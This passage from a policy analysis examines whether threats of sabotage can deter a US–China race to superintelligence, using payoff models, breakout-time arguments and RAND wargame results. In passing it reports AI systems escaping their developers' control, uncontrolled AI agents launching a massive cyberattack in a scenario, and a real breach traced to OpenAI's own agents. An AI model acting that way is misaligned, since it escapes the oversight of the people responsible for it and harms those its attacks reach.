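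Barnett and Scher, drawing on Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, say that deterrence also requires clear red lines that both sides know about and that the threatening state can monitor. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state could enlarge its data centres and training runs in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line, but argue that deterrence doesn't always need a precise one. For example, nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Similarly, Delaney argues that Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

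In both examples, people can recognise the provocation when it happens. But research could become autonomous gradually, with no such moment. Coding agents already do some of the work, and the human share could shrink from month to month. A red line at full autonomy might leave little time to act, while an earlier one could make ordinary commercial work count as a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that mild sabotage can itself warn a rival that it has gone too far. But a covert attack works as a warning only if the rival discovers it and understands the reason for it.

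Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that China, if it feared losing its power, would act on that fear and delay American AI by at least six months.

### Whether the threat would prevent the attempt

A state may ignore even a believable threat of sabotage if it has little to lose. Rehman and colleagues argue that halting its own AI development would leave a state about as badly off as a successful attack would, since it loses the programme either way. On that view, the state might as well try to develop AI despite the threat.

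Suppose a bid for dominance costs a state 10 and success is worth 100, and the state would be safe if it held back. If its rivals can stop the project with probability *m* but do no other harm, the bid is worth

100 × (1 − *m*) − 10.

This is positive until *m* reaches 90%. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the prize and with any extra harm the state suffers when its rivals stop it.

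| Value of success | Extra loss if stopped | Chance of being stopped needed to deter the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 66% |

The more a government expects to gain from advanced AI, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it. Governments that believe AI will bring a decisive advantage are therefore harder to deter, and the same belief makes them want to stop each other. Adding punishment strengthens deterrence far more than modest improvements in sabotage do. This may be why the top level of the ladder includes threats to targets unrelated to AI, but those threats bring back the danger of a wider war.

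Fear of losing control of its own system would also help deter a state. If the state in the first row believed its finished system had a 10% chance of escaping control, and counted that as a loss of 500, a 75% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods could push it towards safer ones. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. The first two points are reasonable, though these effects would slow a race rather than prevent it. But the evidence would be ambiguous, since a state might fortify its data centres only because others had threatened to attack them.

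*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* identifies another weakness. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block an attack. As a project neared completion, its owner would therefore have a reason to rush, and its rival a reason to strike while it still could.

Delaney's remaining claim is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks there is about a 60% chance of this if China did attack. Multiplying his three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. This figure is hard to interpret because he defines the claim about China as true only if attacks actually delay American AI. If the threat worked so well that nobody had to attack, the claim would count as false. The 25% is therefore closer to an estimate of the chance that sabotage will force a settlement than of the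 chance that deterrence will keep the peace.

### When the loser can't retaliate

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a global disaster may not slow a race. Tan's model doesn't include sabotage, but it helps to show when sabotage would have to work. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost, *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize, *V*, of which the other state receives a share, *S*. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster, *D*. The expected payoffs are:

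- deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to deploy first once the prize is larger than

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π].

This threshold does not depend on *D*. If *I* is 10, π is 80%, *D* is 1,000 and the loser gets nothing, a state will deploy when the prize is above 12.5, even though deployment is worth its risks only when the prize is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, for example, a state expects −130 from deploying first and −200 from letting its rival deploy, so each state rushes, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Doubling *D* to 2,000 raises the upper threshold to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

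In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits can survive, because its ability to retaliate deters its enemy. Waiting then has a payoff of about 0, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan sees no equivalent ability to retaliate in an AGI race, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the loser received more than about 44% of the prize of 100, each state would rather let the other go first. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize by treaty and requiring developers to pay large deposits, which they would forfeit if they deployed a system without safety certification. But no authority could make a great power pay one.

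Tan also assumes that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. If the other deploys with probability *q*, waiting has an expected payoff of −200*q* in the example, and is better than deploying when *q* is below 65%. Sabotage is one way to lower *q*. A state with more than a 35% chance of stopping its rival's project would do better to wait than to deploy, if the sabotage did not harm the state itself. If retaliation brought an expected loss of 50, the chance would have to be above 60%.

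MAIM could therefore work in Tan's setting, but only before deployment, since afterwards the loser would have nothing left to threaten. Transparency could backfire near the end of the race. Tan warns that a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Secure against thieves but open to rivals

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and favour an international halt to frontier AI, treat MAIM as one version of a situation they call Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, with or without an agreement. Its stability depends on how well each country can see and disrupt the others' work, and on breakout time, how long a country would need to move secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI.

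The response has to take less time than the breakout. Suppose a government would need four months to discover a secret project, one month to decide what to do and three months to disrupt it. If the breakout time is ten months, the government has two months to spare. If better algorithms cut the breakout time to six months, the threat no longer works, even though neither side has become worse at spying or sabotage.

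States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They could also delete their most capable models, but that would be hard to verify.

Their other condition is security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but not rival states. This may be possible today, because intelligence agencies have more money, skill and patience than most gangs. But AI could help less skilled hackers do what only states could do before. Developers would then need better security, which would also keep out some foreign spies. If gangs became nearly as capable as states, no level of security would keep out gangs while letting in spies, and governments would have to replace spying with agreed inspections.

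Leaving a gap in cybersecurity for foreign governments would also be difficult politically. Delaney lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the measures that would support MAIM. An American president could hardly defend that while Congress accuses Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this situation as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. Even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other's dominance, they could still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher are interested in the regime partly because its monitoring could prepare the way for an agreed halt.

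### Restraint and resilience

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing MAIM's threats with restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies on resilience and new ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, and is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

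Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. The state in the table values success at 100 and would suffer an extra loss of 50 if stopped. It should hold back if its rivals have a 70% chance of stopping it, but race if better protection cuts that chance to 30%. The same protection also gives its rivals less reason to attack, so a false alarm is less likely to start a war.

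Whether a state should threaten sabotage or rely on resilience depends on what superintelligence could do. Resilience is enough if a state can tolerate coming second, but it wouldn't protect the loser if the first superintelligence could overcome any defence or escape human control.

Restraint would deal with that danger, but it needs verification. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. But the threat would also give states a reason to keep inspectors away from potential targets. Resilience has a practical advantage, because a government can begin alone and without first deciding how close superintelligence is.

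### Chinese views and the incident channel

Most of the argument about how Beijing would behave under MAIM comes from outside China. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Delaney is less sure. He reports that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Kyle Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and wide adoption supports Delaney's doubt.

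If Chinese leaders are sceptical about superintelligence, they have little reason to threaten a war over it, and they may recognise the danger too late. Even if they come to fear an American project, they may prefer stealing or copying the model to threatening war, although a shortage of chips could keep them from making full use of it. Washington might also dismiss a genuine threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that amounted to little.

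Supporters of MAIM therefore have the awkward task of making China more concerned about a race to superintelligence, which is one of the measures on Delaney's list. American officials would be encouraging a nuclear rival to see an American project as a threat to its existence, while Patell and Guest want them to persuade it that the project is not such a threat.

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could reduce some of these dangers. One government could use it to warn the other that an AI system had escaped its developer's control, or to ask whether an intrusion was deliberate. A state that had carried out a limited attack could explain what it had done and why, and say that it planned nothing further. Regular contact might also help the two sides discuss red lines before a crisis.

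But a government can only pass on what it knows. If Beijing had used the channel to ask about an intrusion like the Hugging Face breach, Washington might have sent an honest denial and had to correct it days later. Beijing could then have taken the correction as proof that the denial was a lie.

Neither government can use the channel to verify what the other says, either. If an official says a new data centre provides a commercial service, the other government would still need inspectors or spies to check. The channel is likely to be most useful after an accident, when both governments want to establish what happened, and least useful after covert sabotage, when the government responsible has a strong reason to conceal its role.

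## What people choose when the competition is played out in exercises

Arguments about deterrence depend on guesses about what frightened officials would do. Some researchers have tried to improve on these guesses by running exercises in which people play the officials. The players have to work out from ambiguous reports what each side knows, which options it has and how much it values each outcome, whereas in a payoff table the modeller decides all of this in advance. Players may also think of options that the modeller left out.

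Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, that a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide as well as in what they decide, particularly if researchers run the game only once or twice. They consider the discussion afterwards essential because it lets players explain their reasoning. A player might admit to ignoring a piece of intelligence, or say that her teammates made her more aggressive.

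### Intelligence Rising

Academics have been developing Intelligence Rising, a game about the arrival of advanced AI, since 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives. In 2024 the developers described patterns from 43 games, based on what the facilitators observed.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that a race usually developed between the technology companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Cooperation was difficult, and governments were often still dealing with the effects of one generation of AI when the next arrived. This lag may help explain the use of force, since a government that understands a danger late has little time left for regulation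 or talks.

Differences in cyber power often decided the outcome. This fits the idea that a state can make up for a weak programme by attacking a strong one, but it is partly a product of the game, because designers and facilitators determine how well a cyberattack works. Facilitators may also remember a dramatic attack better than an uneventful game.

### Breakwater

RAND built Breakwater, a two-player game, to study preventive action. The players compete in an AI race and can attack each other's AI sector with military force, cyberattacks or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft. A player might do this to take the lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. The researchers want to know when players attack, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

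RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of a game, which are too preliminary to treat as estimates of how often a government would attack. The design is still useful because a person plays each side, and two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence and misjudge what the other believes. In the earlier example of a doubtful alarm, by contrast, the worried government had a fixed 10% belief that its rival was making a secret dash. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a broader game about how AGI would affect relations between states.

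### The Day After exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises on American policy, participants play only one side. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours without preparing. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on intelligence reports and public information. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their staffs and recommend one to the president. In a second turn, they get an update and advise the president again.

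RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, so it uses the exercises to find out what officials would want to know and have ready. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, but the reports on the scenarios closest to sabotage cover only four to seven runs each.

### A closing window for sabotage

The Cyber Surprise scenario gives players the strongest reason to consider sabotage. RAND ran six sessions of it in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the results.

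In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has a system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. China starts rapidly fixing weaknesses in its networks, and American spies lose access they have had for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the culprit could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party.

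Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" and feared a lasting shift in power. They had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

Their reasoning resembles the earlier comparison between attacking now and waiting, except that here the means of attack was disappearing. Suppose a government sees a 40% chance that a rival's system will cause it a loss of 100. Sabotage would work half the time and would cause the government a loss of 10 whether or not it worked. Acting now is worth 0.4 × 50 − 10, or 10. If the government waits a month, it will learn whether the danger is real and can attack only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.4 × (50 − 10), or 16, if sabotage would still work half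 the time, but only 0.4 × (20 − 10), or 4, if the government loses access during that month and the chance of success falls to 20%. In the second case the government should act now, despite a 60% chance that there is no danger.

The first sign of trouble in this scenario was China improving its own security. In the contest example with equal budgets, better defences left both states better off. But the players' reaction suggests that a sudden improvement in one state's defences could look like a threat to a rival, especially one that depends on spying to know what the other side is doing.

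### Two Moonshots

Players in the Two Moonshots scenario faced less immediate pressure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players had to judge whether to believe the intelligence report and the company, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

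Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's AI progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. That could be dangerous, because those procedures give officials a chance to discover that an alarm is false.

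Not all of these recommendations called for sabotage, since a government can also counter China's progress with export controls. Participants often proposed domestic measures, such as investing capital, relaxing energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data.

The split over safety is also relevant to the earlier argument that fear of catastrophe can make sabotage more attractive to a state that has paused its own programme. In Two Moonshots, the players who worried most about safety leaned towards an agreement. However, no agreement was yet in place for China to be secretly breaking, so they did not face the situation in which that argument is strongest.

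### When players don't know who attacked

In Robot Insurgency, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government struggles to identify the attacker. Across four runs, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. About a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had retaliated against China by then would have hit the wrong target. OpenAI also took about a week to trace the real attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

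Many players in Cyber Surprise favoured aggressive measures even though they were unsure who had launched the attacks. One likely reason is that disabling LING MAO could protect the United States even if somebody else was responsible. A government can sabotage a dangerous system without knowing who attacked it, which it would need to know in order to retaliate.

In the Societal Warfare scenario, the United States is the victim of sabotage. China exploits American anger about AI, including job losses, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 with players who included former federal officials. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that the players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart in time to respond. It also warns that ordinary diplomatic,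 economic and cyber responses might not be enough. If so, the threat of punishment would deter sabotage less than assumed in the earlier examples, because the penalty might come late or be too small.

### How far to trust the results

Six sessions with up to 16 people each could produce nearly 100 opinions, but people in the same room influence one another, so the number of independent results is closer to six. If four of six groups had chosen sabotage, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Wargame specialists writing in War on the Rocks say that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables because resources are limited, but that this would be unacceptable in other sciences. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines 26 games, including Cyber Surprise. This can reveal common concerns,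 but players in different scenarios weren't making the same choice.

The players advising on Chinese threats have been mostly American, though other exercises have included more nationalities. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers games with participants from the United States, Europe and Asia. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, worked with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, but on a crisis in which criminals exploit an AI model. These exercises provide little evidence about Chinese leaders, because an American who plays one mainly shows what Americans believe about China.

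A scenario can also lead players toward a particular answer. Players who are told they are losing their access will naturally talk about using it, and players who have to recommend a response may feel that doing nothing is a failure. RAND's questions probably have a similar effect. Participants in Cyber Surprise repeatedly asked for clearer "playbooks", or plans for a crisis, but one purpose of the Day After series is to find out which playbooks the government needs.

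The players also had nothing real to lose. In the Day After exercises, RAND writes the scenario in advance, so nobody on the Chinese side can respond to the players' choices. Real US officials also discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963, but their government didn't do it. Low stakes could bias players towards cooperation too, since a player who offers China a generous deal doesn't have to defend it to Congress.

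### Where players and models differ

The exercises do support an assumption common to many of the models, that the expected value of winning drives aggressive choices. Two Moonshots also fits the race model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND, in which countries weigh the benefits of coming first against the risks of AI. The players gave much the same reasons for their choices, though they had not been given a formula.

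The models are less realistic in assigning each government a single fixed set of payoffs. Players given the same briefing disagreed about how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be, and they recommended opposite policies.

Players also considered more than the two choices in a typical payoff table. Stealing LING MAO, for example, could have narrowed the gap without slowing China down. In RAND's economic games, players worried that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could mean losing economic and geopolitical ground. A model in which the rival is the only source of danger leaves out this domestic risk.

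The Day After exercises can't test whether two governments would end up sabotaging each other, as in Root's model, because the players make choices for only one government. They also have only two turns, which is too few to show whether the prospect of future cooperation restrains anyone. Intelligence Rising and Breakwater have people on competing sides, but a researcher would have to run the same game many times with and without verification to learn how much it helps.

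### An experiment with three variables

A simple experiment could vary verification, the cost of attack and the size of the prize separately. Pairs of strangers would play once, for real money. They would promise not to sabotage each other, then each would secretly decide whether to keep the promise. As in the earlier payoff table, each would get 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both sabotaged, and a player who cooperated alone would get 0.

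The researchers would randomly assign each pair to one of eight versions:

- **Verification:** a player who sabotages a cooperator has a 20% or an 80% chance of being caught and losing 4.
- **Cost of attack:** every saboteur pays either nothing or 0.5.
- **Size of the prize:** sabotaging a cooperator pays either 4 or 10, before any cost or penalty.

The table shows how sure a player who cares only about money should be that the other will cooperate before cooperating too.

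| Chance of being caught | Cost of attack | Prize of 4 | Prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 20% | 0.5 | 63% | No level is enough |
| 80% | 0 | 31% | No level is enough |
| 80% | 0.5 | 16% | No level is enough |

Better verification should therefore reduce sabotage when the prize is smaller but make no difference when it is larger. Before choosing, players would also estimate the chance that their partner would cooperate, and earn a bonus for accuracy. If people sabotaged partners they expected to cooperate, even when cooperation paid better, they would probably be trying to beat the other player as well as earn money.

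The researchers would need about 180 people to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sabotage from 50% to 30% when they changed one variable. Testing whether verification has a different effect when the prize is large would take about four times as many people, if the two effects also differed by 20 percentage points.

A second stage could use experienced officials and a realistic scenario. Each group would read the same briefing except for one sentence, which would vary how reliable inspections were, how severely China would retaliate or how long an AGI lead would last. Each official would write a private recommendation before the discussion and another afterwards. The first recommendations would give 10 to 16 independent opinions per session instead of one group result, and comparing them with the second would show whether discussion made people more or less willing to attack. Repeating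 the exercise in Chinese with former Chinese officials would test whether they respond to the same things as Americans.
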